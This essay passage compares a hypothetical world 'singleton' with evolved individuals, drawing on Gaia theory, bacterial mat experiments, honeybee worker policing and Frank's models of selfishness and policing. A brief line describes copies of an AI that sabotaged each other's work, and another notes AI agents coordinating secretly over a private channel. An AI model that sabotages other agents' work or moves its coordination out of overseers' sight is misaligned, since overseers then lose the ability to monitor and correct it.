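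He therefore prefers to change which minds do best. For example, a government could tax outsourcing and use the money to support eudaemonic minds. Selection would continue, but the government would set its terms. He doubts that a free market alone would achieve this. The ruthless minds could use their wealth to rob the others or influence the law, and eudaemonic minds might lose their values over the generations. Individuals would also contribute too little, because each would know that their own contribution would hardly affect the distant future.

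A single country cannot keep up such a policy for long if its neighbours don't join in. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One pursues growth alone and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other supports eudaemonic minds and grows by 2 per cent. After a century, the second country has 27 per cent of their combined economy, and after two centuries 12 per cent. Selection has returned at the higher level of countries. The second country may also foresee this and drop its policy early. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run, because no outside competitor would penalise it for producing less than it could.

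The argument applies only to restraints that reduce output, as Bostrom acknowledges. A country that suppresses fraud may become richer, so competition between countries can spread laws against fraud. In the same way, competition among groups of cells favoured groups that suppressed cheats. Bostrom wants a singleton for the protections that would put a group at a competitive disadvantage, and selection among groups would not produce those.

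### The loss of outside correction

Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that the lack of competitors would also make a bad singleton hard to correct. A state with a ruinous economic system may fall behind other states, which can invade or intervene. Its people may emigrate, foreign technology may reach it, and prosperous neighbours may inspire reform or revolution. None of this could happen to a singleton. If its government failed, the whole civilisation would suffer, with no healthier society to copy.

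Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce this risk by keeping a variety of societies within it. A region with a failing school system could then learn from its neighbours. But the central agency would decide how much the regions could differ, and a bad agency could abolish the differences. Removing competition among states to protect eudaemonic minds from ruthless rivals would also protect bad rulers.

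### A planet without competitors

Biologists have already argued about a similar case. In the 1970s the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed that living things keep the Earth fit for life by regulating the chemistry of the atmosphere, and possibly the climate. They called this system Gaia. Lovelock compared it to an organism because a body also keeps its temperature and chemistry within narrow limits.

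Richard Dawkins objected in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), which Meynell and Lopez quote at length in *Gaia*. He argued that bodies regulate themselves well because individuals that did it better passed on more of their genes. If planets had acquired the ability in the same way, there would have to have been rival Gaias, and the universe would be full of dead planets whose regulation had failed, with a few successful ones among them. The successful planets would also have to send copies of their life to new planets. Dawkins doubted that selection within one planet could produce such regulation instead, since organisms that made sacrifices for the good of all would lose out to neighbours that didn't.

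Dawkins's objection applies to a singleton with little change. Independent colonies within reach would be rivals, so a singleton could have independent offspring only if they travelled too far away to affect it again. Bostrom expects a singleton that colonises space to prevent its colonies from becoming independent by giving its colonists a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. Such a singleton would grow without producing independent offspring for selection to act on.

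An equation devised by the geneticist George Price makes the problem precise. Bourrat (2023), in *A Pricean Formalization of Gaia*, uses a version that splits the change in a population's average trait into two terms. For a population of groups, it can take this form:

change in the average = *H*² × *β* × Var(*Z*) + average change within groups

*Z* is the trait of each group, such as its share of cooperators, and Var(*Z*) measures how much the groups differ. *β* measures how strongly the trait affects a group's growth, and *H*² measures how faithfully groups pass it on. When there is only one group, Var(*Z*) is zero, so the first term is zero however useful the trait may be. In the earlier example with microbes, the share of cooperators fell within each group and rose overall only because the two groups differed, so with a single group it would have fallen.

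Bourrat nevertheless defends Gaia using the second term, because change within a group may come from selection among its parts. The best-known illustration is Daisyworld, a 1983 model by Lovelock and Andrew Watson of a planet with black and white daisies. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, while white ones reflect it and keep cool. When the planet gets too hot, the white daisies do better and spread, which cools it, and when it gets too cold, the black ones spread and warm it. The planet's temperature stays fairly steady although selection acts only on the daisies. *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants* (Boyle, Moody and colleagues, 2025) models similar competition between versions of the chemical cycles that run through the Earth's life, air and oceans.

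Daisyworld works because what helps each daisy also helps the planet. A singleton could acquire some useful features this way. For example, if people move to towns with clean water, those towns grow and the world becomes healthier. But a town could attract factories by ignoring a worldwide limit on pollution, and then selection among towns would make the world worse. So selection among the parts can't be relied on to produce defences against defection, which by definition benefits the part at the expense of the whole.

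### Competing lines of bacteria

An experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* shows what competition among groups can add. The ancestral cells live separately and form smooth colonies on a plate. In a vial of still broth, mutants appear that make a glue that holds their daughter cells together. These wrinkly cells form a mat at the surface, where oxygen is plentiful. But making the glue takes resources, and mutants that don't make it soon arise in the mat. These smooth cells cheat by using the mat's oxygen without contributing glue, and as they multiply, the mat weakens and collapses.

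In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (2014), Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues made the cheats part of the mat's life cycle, where they served as a primitive version of eggs. A single wrinkly colony founded each mat. After six days, the mat had to be intact and contain smooth cells, the cheats, which the researchers moved to a fresh vial. Within three days, those cells had to produce new wrinkly mutants, and a colony of the most common wrinkly type founded the next mat.

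The researchers first followed 120 separate lines of mats without replacing any that failed. All had died out by the sixth generation, mostly because their mats did not produce enough smooth cells in time. They then divided 120 lines into 15 sets of eight. Whenever a line failed, a randomly chosen survivor from the same set took its place, so a successful line could leave two or more. About five of the eight lines in each set still failed in every generation. At that rate, 120 lines without replacements would have shrunk to less than one within six generations. With replacements, every set still had living lines after ten generations.

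The surviving lines had also improved on their ancestors. They left more offspring mats, although each mat contained fewer cells. The increase in offspring is the less certain result, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4 per cent of the time. The main change was that cells switched between the wrinkly and smooth forms earlier and more reliably. In the most successful line, a mutation that made copying errors more common had turned a run of seven identical DNA letters into a switch. Adding a letter turned off a gene that controlled the glue, and removing it turned the gene back on. This line's descendants took over all eight places in their set.

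In a comparison experiment, the lines competed in the same way, but the researchers discarded the smooth cells and used wrinkly cells to start both stages.

| Compared with the ancestors | Smooth cells founded the second stage | Wrinkly cells founded both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring mats per line | More | More |
| Cells per mat | Fewer | More |
| Mats that produced smooth cells | More | Fewer |

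When wrinkly cells founded both stages, the lines did better because their cells did better. When smooth cells founded the second stage, the lines did better even though their cells did worse, which is what biologists expect when selection begins to favour the whole over its parts. Both experiments had competition among lines, so that competition was not enough to start a transition, and how the mats reproduced also mattered.

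These mats had only begun a transition, since the researchers still provided the vials, set the timetable and replaced the failed lines. Rainey, who took part in the experiment, thinks groups need such outside help at first, because selection among groups cannot explain how groups first came to vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Reeds might have helped early mats in nature this way, but nothing outside a singleton could help it.

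### The last survivor of a competition

An evolved individual may need rivals to arise, but it does not need them to go on existing. If all honeybee colonies but one died, the survivor would still be an evolved individual. Its workers would still feed the queen's young, because its ancestors had competed with other colonies for millions of years. A singleton might likewise inherit its defences from a time when it was one of several competing blocs.

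Doolittle, whose idea of selection by persistence Jacob and Pourdavood adopted, uses a similar argument to defend Gaia. In 1981 he made much the same objection as Dawkins, but he later changed his mind. In *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia* (2019), he points out that all living things descend from a single ancestral cell or species, the last universal common ancestor. Other cells lived at the same time, and some founded lineages that later died out, so life on Earth is the sole survivor of a population. In *Darwinizing Gaia* (2025), he suggests that it survived partly because its members could acquire each other's genes and recycle each other's materials. They could recycle materials because their shared chemistry made most of them food for something else.

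A singleton that grew out of the last surviving bloc could inherit an effective tax system or a loyal civil service in this way. How much this explains depends on why the bloc won. In *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, Hermida and Okasha (2025) imagine that grey squirrels find food more easily than red squirrels and drive them to extinction, which happens only because of competition among individual squirrels. Similarly, if a bloc wins because each of its firms makes better products, its victory doesn't show that the bloc is well organised as a whole. But if it wins because its government coordinates the economy in a war, competition has favoured a feature of the bloc itself. Rainey compares the replacement of one human society by another to the spread of grey squirrels in Britain.

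Even in a well-organised bloc, some of the features that helped it defeat other blocs, such as loyalty against an outside enemy, would lose their purpose once it had no enemies. The features that remained useful would still need something to maintain them. When the researchers stopped using smooth cells to found new mats, the bacteria within ten generations became less likely to produce them. A honeybee colony with no rivals would eventually face the same difficulty, because if a mutation made its workers lay more of their own eggs, no colony without the mutation could replace it.

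This defence works best for Shulman's groups of copied minds. If such groups copied themselves as groups and competed over many generations, the last one left could be an evolved individual for the same reason as the last honeybee colony. A coalition formed by treaty among several surviving groups would be different because, even if each member had evolved as a whole, the coalition would be new and would never have competed with other coalitions. The defence is harder to apply to human states, because there have been few of them and they have rarely left offspring.

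### Survival without offspring

Doolittle's other argument relies on selection by persistence, in which things become more common just by lasting longer. For example, 1,000 planets might each have a singleton, too far apart to affect one another. One hundred of these singletons have a reliable way to replace a failed ruler, which reduces their risk of collapse from 50 to 10 per cent per century. After five centuries, about 59 of those 100 survive, along with about 28 of the other 900. The share with reliable succession has risen from 10 to 68 per cent, although no singleton has had offspring or competed directly with another. Doolittle adds that such improvements can accumulate, because a singleton that survives longer has more time to acquire another improvement.

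Hermida and Okasha accept that this is a genuine kind of natural selection when there is a population. They also accept that it can give a feature a function at the level of the whole, even if the feature first appeared as a by-product. Selection would then explain why the feature lasts, but not where it came from. They see a problem in extending the argument from a population to a single thing. If there were only one singleton, its survival might depend on whether it had reliable succession, but no process would have sorted it from singletons without reliable succession.

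McShea's doubt that survival alone can build anything complex applies here too. In the example, the number of singletons falls from 1,000 to 87, and the better ones don't produce copies to replace those lost. Similarly, each line in the first bacterial group could persist but not multiply, and all 120 soon died out. The experiment shows how much the second group gained when successful lines could replace failed ones. It doesn't show that persistence always fails, since the laboratory conditions were harsh and a planet might face much smaller risks.

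People living in an old singleton would also find it hard to tell good organisation from luck. Bostrom makes this point about the history of life. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life appears, it dies out before intelligent observers evolve. Every observer would still look back on a long record of survival, because there would be no observers on the other planets. Similarly, a thousand years of stability would be weak evidence of good organisation if only the inhabitants of lasting singletons were around to judge.

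Doolittle also argues that a single entity always contains competitors of its own. He compares life to bacteria in a chemostat, a vessel that keeps cells growing at a constant density. At any moment, all the cells in it are in effect competing to be the ancestor of every cell at some later time. The same could happen inside a singleton if one region's institutions gradually replaced those of every other region. The part that spread best would win, but its success might not be good for the whole, just as a part of an animal's body that spreads in this way may be a tumour.

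If there are many singletons, persistence can explain why the older ones tend to be stable, but not how the first one became stable, which is the case that matters for humanity.

### Design in place of selection

People can also build things that work, without waiting for selection to produce them. Engineers give a bridge supports that hold it up, although bridges have no offspring. The founders of a singleton could study how earlier governments failed and write a constitution that avoided the same mistakes. Bostrom relies on this kind of foresight when he proposes to tax some kinds of mind and support others. A singleton could therefore have defences without having evolutionary rivals, but it would owe them to its designers, so it would not be an evolved individual in the biologists' sense.

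A biologist can often predict an evolved individual's traits by asking what would help it reproduce, but a designed singleton would serve whatever purposes its designers gave it. For example, knowing how animals suppress cancer wouldn't help anyone predict that a dictator might build a secret police force that kept the dictator in office and harmed everyone else.

Design also works better when designers can learn from failures. An engineer can test a model bridge until it breaks, but nobody could test a whole singleton that way. A singleton could run trials inside its borders, for example by letting provinces try different laws and spreading the ones that worked. It could also break up failing provinces and split successful ones to replace them. Rainey thinks human groups could evolve as units only under rules like these, enforced from outside, and a singleton would have the power to enforce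 them. But the provinces would then be the evolving individuals, and the singleton would act like the researchers who replaced failed lines of bacteria.

Trials among provinces would reveal little about failures at the top. Bostrom says that a singleton need not forbid new ways of living, since it could step in later if one of them threatened its constitution. That assumes that whoever has to step in is still able and willing. For individual minds that modify themselves, he suggests a safety pact in which a mind, before making a change, gives a trusted copy of itself the authority to reverse the change. A singleton could give a constitutional court a similar power over its government. The court would supply some of the correction that neighbouring states provide today, but its power, unlike theirs, would depend on the singleton it was supposed to correct.

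### Organisms without a population

In 2009 the biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann proposed that an organism is a living unit whose parts cooperate a great deal and conflict very little. This definition depends on how the parts behave now, so a biologist can apply it without knowing whether the unit has rivals or offspring.

Meynell and Lopez make a related distinction in their defence of Gaia. They reserve the term "Darwinian individual" for a member of a population that can evolve by natural selection, and argue that an organism need not be a Darwinian individual. They draw on research into holobionts, which are animals or plants together with the microbes that live in them. A person and their gut bacteria may work together closely, even if the bacteria came from many sources and do not pass to the next generation as a set. Meynell and Lopez think the Earth could also be an organism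 in this sense. Selection could have shaped many of its features by acting on living things within it, although the planet has never competed or reproduced.

A singleton could therefore be an organism without being an evolved individual, though not every singleton would be an organism. A world republic might count as one if its citizens worked together closely and rarely tried to exploit one another. A dictatorship that ruled by terror would not, even if it had complete control, because its subjects would resist whenever they could. The liberal singleton that Bostrom describes, in which people pursue many different goals, might fall in between.

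Calling a peaceful world republic an organism would describe how its citizens behave, but it wouldn't explain why they behave that way or give any reason to expect them to continue. Unlike an animal's cells, the citizens would not be clones, and the republic would have no ancestors that selection had favoured for keeping conflict low, so it would have to limit conflict by other means.

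## How organisms and insect colonies suppress cheating, and what this predicts for a singleton

Animals and insect colonies limit internal conflict in two main ways. They keep their parts so closely related that a part gains little in evolutionary terms by cheating, or they take away what a cheat would gain. The biologist Steven Frank calls the second "repression of competition", and his *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation* (2003) ranks it beside selection for helping relatives as one of the two main forces behind cooperation in the history of life. An animal's cells cooperate mainly because they are clones, while a honeybee colony depends heavily on policing. A singleton made of rival states would therefore need very different controls from one made of copies of a single program.

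### Controls inside an animal

Most animals start as a single cell, a stage that biologists call a bottleneck. Suppose 1 per cent of a body's cells carry a mutation that makes them multiply at the expense of the rest. If each offspring grew from 100 cells picked at random, 63 per cent of the offspring would start with at least one of these cheats, which could then spread inside them. If each grew from one cell, 99 per cent would be free of the mutation. The other 1 per cent would consist entirely of cheats, so they would tend to grow badly, and selection among bodies would remove them.

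How a group forms also seems to affect how far it can evolve towards being a single individual. Animals evolved from groups of cloned cells. Cellular slime moulds, by contrast, are amoebae that live alone until food runs short, when thousands of them crawl together and build a stalk. The cells in the stalk die, and those on top become spores. The cells that gather need not be relatives, so a strain that avoids the stalk can benefit from the deaths of others. Slime moulds still spend most of their lives as single cells, as the theory predicts, although they also differ from animals in many other ways.

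The bottleneck can't prevent new mutations as the body grows. Many animals limit the damage by setting aside the germline, the cells that will become eggs and sperm, early in development. A mutant skin cell may then kill the animal, but it can't pass its mutation to the next generation. Bourke describes a proposal by Kern Reeve and Robert Jeanne for why natural selection would favor other cells giving up reproduction. The other cell lines are, on average, most closely related to the line with the fewest mutations, so their genes do best if that line reproduces. Early separation isn't essential, however, since plants grow their flowers from ordinary shoots.

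Conflict can also occur among the genes inside one cell. Animals have two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and each egg or sperm receives only one. In meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, each copy normally has a 50 per cent chance of being passed on. Some genes raise their own chance above 50 per cent, which biologists call meiotic drive. Meiotic drive is rare, but a gene that reached 90 per cent of offspring could spread even if it reduced its carriers' number of offspring by 40 per cent, because 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is more than the normal 0.5.

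Drive harms genes elsewhere in the genome, which usually gain nothing from it, so selection favours mutations that make meiosis fair again. Frank credits Egbert Leigh with seeing that fairness matters because, when every chromosome has the same chance of being passed on, a chromosome can leave more copies only by helping the whole animal leave more offspring. Most genes pass through meiosis fairly, but some drive genes persist.

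Mitochondria pose a similar problem because they have their own DNA and multiply inside the cell. If both parents contributed them, two different lines would compete in every offspring, and the line that copied itself faster could win even if it supplied less energy. Most animals inherit mitochondria only from the mother, so those in one animal are nearly identical and there is little competition between different lines. The drawback is that a male's mitochondria die with him, so selection does not directly remove mitochondrial mutations that harm only males.

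Bourke points out that evolution had largely settled these conflicts among genes, and between cells and their mitochondria, before the first animals appeared. This is partly why cells could join without bringing old conflicts with them. A world federation, by contrast, would inherit any civil wars, corrupt ministries and disputed elections that its member states had failed to resolve.

A growing body also needs to control mutant cells that have already appeared. Cells check their DNA before they divide, and a badly damaged cell normally stops dividing or kills itself. Many kinds of cell can divide only a limited number of times. Immune cells destroy some of the abnormal cells that remain. The body needs several safeguards because a mutation can disable the ones inside a cell. Cancers still get past all of them. Bourke explains that a cancer's interests differ from the body's because the mutations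 that drive it are absent from the eggs and sperm.

### Why a honeybee destroys her sister's eggs

A honeybee colony can't rely on relatedness to the same extent. The queen mates with ten or more males, so most workers are half-sisters. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker's *r* is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to her brother, the queen's son. Her *r* to another worker's son is half her *r* to that worker, so it depends on how many males the queen has mated with.

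| Males the queen has mated with | *r* between workers | *r* to another worker's son | *r* to the queen's son | Workers expected to lay without policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 54% |

A worker always does best by raising her own sons. But once the queen has mated with more than two males, the worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. So her genes benefit both when she lays eggs herself and when she destroys other workers' eggs.

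Ratnieks and Visscher (1989), in *Worker policing in the honeybee*, confirmed that honeybee workers destroy each other's eggs and found that they discriminate strongly against male eggs laid by workers. According to Visscher (1996), *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, fewer than 1 in 100 worker-laid eggs escaped. Early experiments also suggested that policing was very wasteful, because workers killed about half of the queen's eggs along with about 98 per cent of those laid by workers.

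Much of that waste seems to have come from researchers moving the eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies. In *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* (Kärcher and Ratnieks, 2014), the queen's eggs stayed where she had laid them. Over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers wrongly removed 9.6 per cent of the eggs in cells for males and 4.1 per cent of those in cells for workers. The queen soon refilled most of the emptied cells, so the lasting loss was about 1.5 per cent in both kinds of cell.

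Honeybee workers still lay male eggs despite policing, so suppressing cheating in the colony depends on continual enforcement. Visscher used differences in an enzyme to work out which of 1,950 male eggs came from workers, then corrected for the eggs that police had already removed. Workers laid about 7 per cent of the male eggs, although the data were consistent with anything from 4 to 14 per cent. Half of the worker-laid eggs disappeared within about half an hour, and only about 1 adult male in 1,000 was a worker's son.

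### What happens without policing

The last column of the table comes from a model in *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* (Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues, 2004). Workers who lay eggs do little other work, so the colony raises fewer young as more of them lay. In a large colony without policing, laying becomes more common until a worker's gain from replacing nephews with sons equals her loss from the colony's lower output. That happens when the share of laying workers reaches (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the relatedness between workers.

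Relatedness alone predicts that 54 per cent of honeybee workers would lay eggs, but in a normal colony no more than 1 in 1,000 does. In the model, policing explains the difference. It makes laying not worthwhile, because a worker that lays gives up useful work and nearly always loses the egg. *When Resistance Is Useless* calls this kind of restraint "acquiescence".

Colonies that have lost their queen can be used to test the model, because their workers usually stop policing and raise a last batch of males before the colony dies. In *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that about 40 per cent of honeybee workers then lay eggs, which they regard as close to a prediction of 54 per cent. But the version of the model for queenless colonies predicts 70 per cent. It correctly predicts that laying becomes far more common, but overestimates how many workers cheat.

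A comparison between species gives similar results. In *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (2006), Wenseleers and Ratnieks studied the honeybee and nine species of wasp, and found that fewer workers lay eggs in species that police more effectively. In colonies with a queen, more workers lay in species whose workers are more closely related, which seems to contradict Hamilton's rule. In queenless colonies, which have no policing, fewer workers lay in those species, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Low relatedness seems to encourage cheating but also to favour stronger policing, and in colonies with a queen the policing has the larger effect.

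Ratnieks and Wenseleers also describe data on 90 species of ants, bees and wasps. Where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, an average of 0.14 per cent of adult males are workers' sons. In the other species, the average is 14 per cent. An earlier analysis of 50 species had found no such effect, and workers in some species police even though the queen mates only once, so relatedness can't be the whole explanation. Policing may also make colonies more productive by forcing workers that would otherwise lay eggs to work. In a few species, the workers that police also lay eggs, so they benefit directly from removing competitors.

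Policing also requires access to the potential cheats. Adult honeybees decide which larvae become queens by controlling their food, and only about 1 female larva in 10,000 becomes one. The theory predicts that more than half would become queens if they could choose. *Melipona* larvae grow in sealed cells with all the food they need, so adults can't stop them from becoming queens. Up to 20 per cent of the female larvae do, which is close to what the theory predicts for their level of relatedness, and the workers then kill the queens the colony can't use.

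In a large group, policing has to be almost perfect to remove every incentive to cheat. In the model of Wenseleers and colleagues, if a colony has 300 workers and its queen lays as many male eggs as 30 laying workers, police would have to destroy 78 per cent of worker-laid eggs before workers had nothing to gain by laying. In a colony of 30,000 with the same kind of queen, they would have to destroy 99.8 per cent. (Both figures use an *r* of 0.3 and assume that each laying worker reduces output by the same amount.) One laying worker in 30,000 hardly affects the colony's output, so only the risk of losing the egg deters her. Similarly, one tax evader in a world of billions would hardly affect total revenue, so only the risk of being caught would deter them.

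### Frank's model of selfishness and policing

These results are about insects, but Frank had already built a more general model in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (1995). Each member of a group has a level of selfishness, *z*, between 0 and 1, and the group's average is *Z*. A member's fitness is

*w* = (*z*/*Z*) × (1 − *Z*)

The first factor is the member's share of the group's output, and the second is the output itself. A member gets a larger share by being more selfish than average, but the group produces less as average selfishness rises.

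If every member of a group has a selfishness of 0.5, each has a fitness of 0.5. When one member of a large group of unrelated members raises its selfishness to 0.6, the average hardly changes, and that member's fitness rises to 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. In a group of clones, a gene that makes one member more selfish makes all of them more selfish, so the average also rises to 0.6 and everyone's fitness falls to 0.4.

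Between these extremes, the group's average moves by a fraction *r* of the member's own change. A small increase in selfishness then adds to fitness at a rate of (1 − *Z*)/*Z*, because the member takes a larger share, and reduces it at a rate of *r*/*Z*, because the group's average rises too. Selfishness settles where the two rates are equal, at *Z* = 1 − *r*, which leaves output at *r*. A group with an *r* of 0.5 loses half of what it could produce. Frank concludes that self-restraint among relatives isn't enough to build complex groups.

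He therefore allows members to pay for policing. One way to write this is to let *A* be the fraction of competition that the group's policing removes, *a* a member's own contribution to policing, and *c* the cost of contributing:

*w* = [*A* − *ca* + (1 − *A*)(*z*/*Z*)] × [1 − (1 − *A*)*Z*]

Members now divide a fraction *A* of the output equally and compete only for the rest. Without policing, output is *r*, so a small contribution to policing costs a member *c* × *r* and returns *r* × (1 − *r*) by protecting output that selfishness would have destroyed. Policing spreads if the return is greater than the cost, that is, if *r* is below 1 − *c*.

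As policing spreads, selfishness does less harm to the group, so selection no longer limits it, and it rises to its maximum of 1. Policing then settles at *r*/[*c*(1 + *r*)], or at 1 if that formula gives more than 1. The results for a cost of 0.1 are as follows.

| *r* | Selfishness without policing | Fitness without policing | Competition that policing removes | Fitness with policing available |
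|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 48% | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 100% | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | None | 0.95 |

When *r* is 0.2, policing raises fitness from 0.2 to 0.9, so a group of distant relatives does nearly as well as a group of near-clones. When *r* is 0.95, complete policing would take 0.1 from fitness to prevent a loss of only 0.05, so it doesn't spread. This fits the difference between animal bodies and honeybee colonies. The formula leaves out whether anyone is able to do the policing, which matters for *Melipona* larvae and cancer cells.

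The members of the well-policed group are also as selfish as they can be. They cooperate only because policing leaves them nothing to compete for, and if it stopped, they would behave worse than a group that had never been policed. In honeybees, however, a worker who tries to cheat gives up useful work, so effective policing also reduces the number who try.

Policing is itself a public good, since a member who polices shares the benefit with everyone else. The net return on a first contribution is *r* × (1 − *r* − *c*), which falls to zero as *r* approaches 0. When *r* is 0.01, policing removes only about 10 per cent of the competition and fitness is about 0.1. When *r* is 0, nobody polices and the group produces nothing.

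Frank (1996) wrote that low relatedness favours the spread of policing more than high relatedness does. *The evolution of competition and policing* cites data from wasps that fit this. But the formula shows that "low" can't mean zero. With a cost of 0.1, selection for policing is strongest when *r* is 0.45. Relatedness in insect colonies with several fathers is not far below that, but among the citizens of a large country, or the countries of the world, it is much nearer zero.

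### A federation of unrelated states

The *r* in Frank's model includes the member's resemblance to itself, so it never reaches zero. In a group of *N* equal strangers, it is 1/*N*. The formula therefore also describes states that share no genes and pursue their own interests, because one state's decision moves the group average by 1/*N*.

At a cost of 0.1, two equal blocs would have an *r* of 0.5 and would police each other completely. Ten equal states would remove 91 per cent of the competition and reach a fitness of 0.83. Two hundred states would remove about 5 per cent and reach a fitness of 0.05. This suggests a federation of a few large powers could enforce its own rules, but one of 200 equal states could not if each state contributed to enforcement voluntarily.

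Frank (1996) found that small differences between members of a group can lead to large differences in how much they contribute to policing. Real states are far from equal, so the largest would probably do most of the policing. They could then exempt themselves from it, like the insects that destroy other workers' eggs and lay their own.

Cooperation between unrelated species suggests another solution, in which enforcement directly benefits the enforcer. Soybean plants house bacteria in root nodules in return for nitrogen, and cut off resources to nodules whose bacteria supply none. Small cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish but sometimes bite healthy tissue. The larger fish chase them or go to another cleaner, and after a chase the cleaner bites less. The plant saves resources and the larger fish gets better service, so Ratnieks and Wenseleers conclude that punishment can evolve even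 when relatedness is zero. They also note that coercion in insect colonies usually makes reproduction more unequal, while coercion between species and among people often makes exchanges fairer.

A federation that enforced its rules in this way would do better when enforcement directly benefits the enforcer. A country protects its own money when it refuses to trade with a partner that doesn't pay its debts, but if it punishes a polluter on the other side of the world, it pays the whole cost and gets a small part of the benefit. To enforce rules against such polluters, the federation would have to pay its enforcers from a common fund or let them keep a share of the fines, though keeping fines would also let them profit from convicting the innocent.

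Human societies have long solved versions of this problem. *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* starts from the same premise, that groups with low relatedness can often keep up cooperation only by repressing competition. One of its examples of how to do this is giving members random chances of reproducing, as in fair meiosis. Ancient Athens applied the same principle to politics by choosing many of its officials by lot, which left ambitious families less to fight over.

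Experiments show that people will give up money to punish others. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. People often reject small offers, even from a stranger they will never meet again. Ratnieks and Wenseleers think this is probably because human social behaviour developed among people who met repeatedly, so that punishing someone led to better treatment later. They also cite a comparison of 15 small-scale societies, in which people cooperated more where they punished uncooperative behaviour more. The pattern in wasps is similar, although cooperative human societies may simply be better at organising punishment.

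Unlike insects, people can agree in advance on how to pay for enforcement. A village that shares an irrigation canal can hire a guard and dismiss one who takes bribes. Such agreements may be the main reason human societies have become so large with so little relatedness among their members. The low figure for 200 states is therefore a prediction about states without such an agreement, and a singleton would need one.

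### Agents with the same goals

If every member of a singleton wanted the same outcome and didn't care who benefited, the singleton would resemble a clone. In Frank's formula, *r* would be close to 1 and policing would waste resources. Bostrom's singleton based on shared values might work this way.

However, the shared goal has to be quite specific. Two parents who both want "my child to get the last place at the school" are competing, even though they use the same words. They would share a goal if both wanted the most able child to get the place, even if they disagreed about which child that was. Many values that Heylighen considers nearly universal, such as health and safety, can be like the parents' first goal when people want them mainly for themselves and their families.

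A singleton like this would also need to know that its members really held the goal. Insect police face the same difficulty, because they judge an egg by signs that another insect may be able to copy. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs in the colonies of another subspecies, and the police there leave the eggs alone, possibly because they smell like the queen's. A singleton based on shared goals could spend less on preventing theft, but it might have to spend some of the savings on testing whether its members are sincere. It would still need people or systems to coordinate the work, since the AI teams described earlier failed patients even though no member tried to cheat.

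### Copies of one AI

Copies of one program could easily reproduce several of an animal's controls on cheating. Every copy could start from one saved file, as Shulman proposes. Unlike a body, a computer could also compare each copy's code with the original, bit by bit, and delete any copy that differed.

This would detect changes to the code but not differences in goals. Anthropic's three copies that sabotaged each other's work had identical code but competing interests, like three rival firms. For such a group, the relevant *r* is nearer to one-third than to 1, and the model predicts that policing would be beneficial. Whether a singleton made of copies needed policing would therefore depend on whether the copies worked towards one result or competed for separate ones.

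The bottleneck would also be less useful than in animals, because a fault in the saved file would reach every copy and no rival group would have a clean file. A cautious designer would therefore keep several independently tested originals, even though this would lose some of the uniformity that made copies attractive.

### Factions, planning and captured police

The three predictions assume that agreement about goals can be treated like genetic relatedness, *r*. Relatedness matters in evolution because it determines which genes spread, but people don't choose their goals to spread their genes. Identical twins may support opposing political parties, and strangers may risk their lives for the same cause. Shared goals can also change within a lifetime, while clones stay genetically identical until mutations make them differ. Biologists can measure *r* between two cells, but any value assigned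 to two governments would be a rough guess.

Honeybee colonies are also peaceful partly because the bees lack information. When the colony raises new queens, a worker would benefit by favouring her full sisters over her half-sisters. According to Bourke, workers can't tell them apart well enough to do so, and Chaline (2004) looked for this favouritism and found none. A colony with ten fathers therefore doesn't split into ten factions. People, by contrast, know who their allies are and can organise in secret, as can AI agents with a private channel. Two hundred states may behave as three alliances, which would make enforcement easier if the alliances balanced each other and harder if one controlled the police.

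Planning also makes a difference. A government can arrest someone for preparing a coup, whereas a bee can destroy only an egg that has already been laid. Plotters can plan too, by waiting until they are strong enough to win. Insects do resist policing, sometimes violently, but their strategies have to evolve over generations, while people can invent one within hours. Bumblebee workers, for example, may kill their mother queen, who eats their eggs, and Wenseleers and colleagues suggest that resistant workers could cause "episodes of revolution" in a species.

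Planning could also help a singleton correct its police. *Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony* (Châline, Martin and Ratnieks) describes a colony whose workers kept destroying eggs after they had lost their queen and failed to raise another. Nearly 13 per cent of the workers had active ovaries, but the police removed every egg, and the colony died without raising any males. A human legislature could have repealed a rule that had become so harmful, if the police still obeyed the legislature.

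Police can also change their standards without colluding. In *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus*, researchers kept groups of ant workers with different kinds of eggs and tested them over nine weeks. In groups kept with worker-laid eggs, the share of unfamiliar worker-laid eggs that survived for a day rose from 4 per cent at the start to 77 per cent at the end. In groups kept with the queen's eggs, the share at the end was 24 per cent. Inspectors who see the same violation every day might similarly come to regard it as normal.

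The most important difference is who does the policing. In small colonies it tends to be the queen, who can watch the other insects herself. In large honeybee colonies, thousands of workers do it, and each has her own genetic reason to destroy eggs laid by the others. Nobody could take control of this policing, because the workers have no commander and corrupting a few of them would change almost nothing. A singleton, by definition, has a single agency at the top. Even if billions of people did the daily work of enforcement, that agency would need the power to overrule them, so anyone who captured it would control the whole system.

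Stewart's condition that agents should bear the consequences of their actions applies to enforcers too. Honeybees meet it automatically, because a worker that polices badly lives in the resulting colony and shares genes with its members. The rulers of a singleton could shield themselves from the effects of bad enforcement, and they could change the rule meant to restrain them.

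## Whether suppression of defection can last

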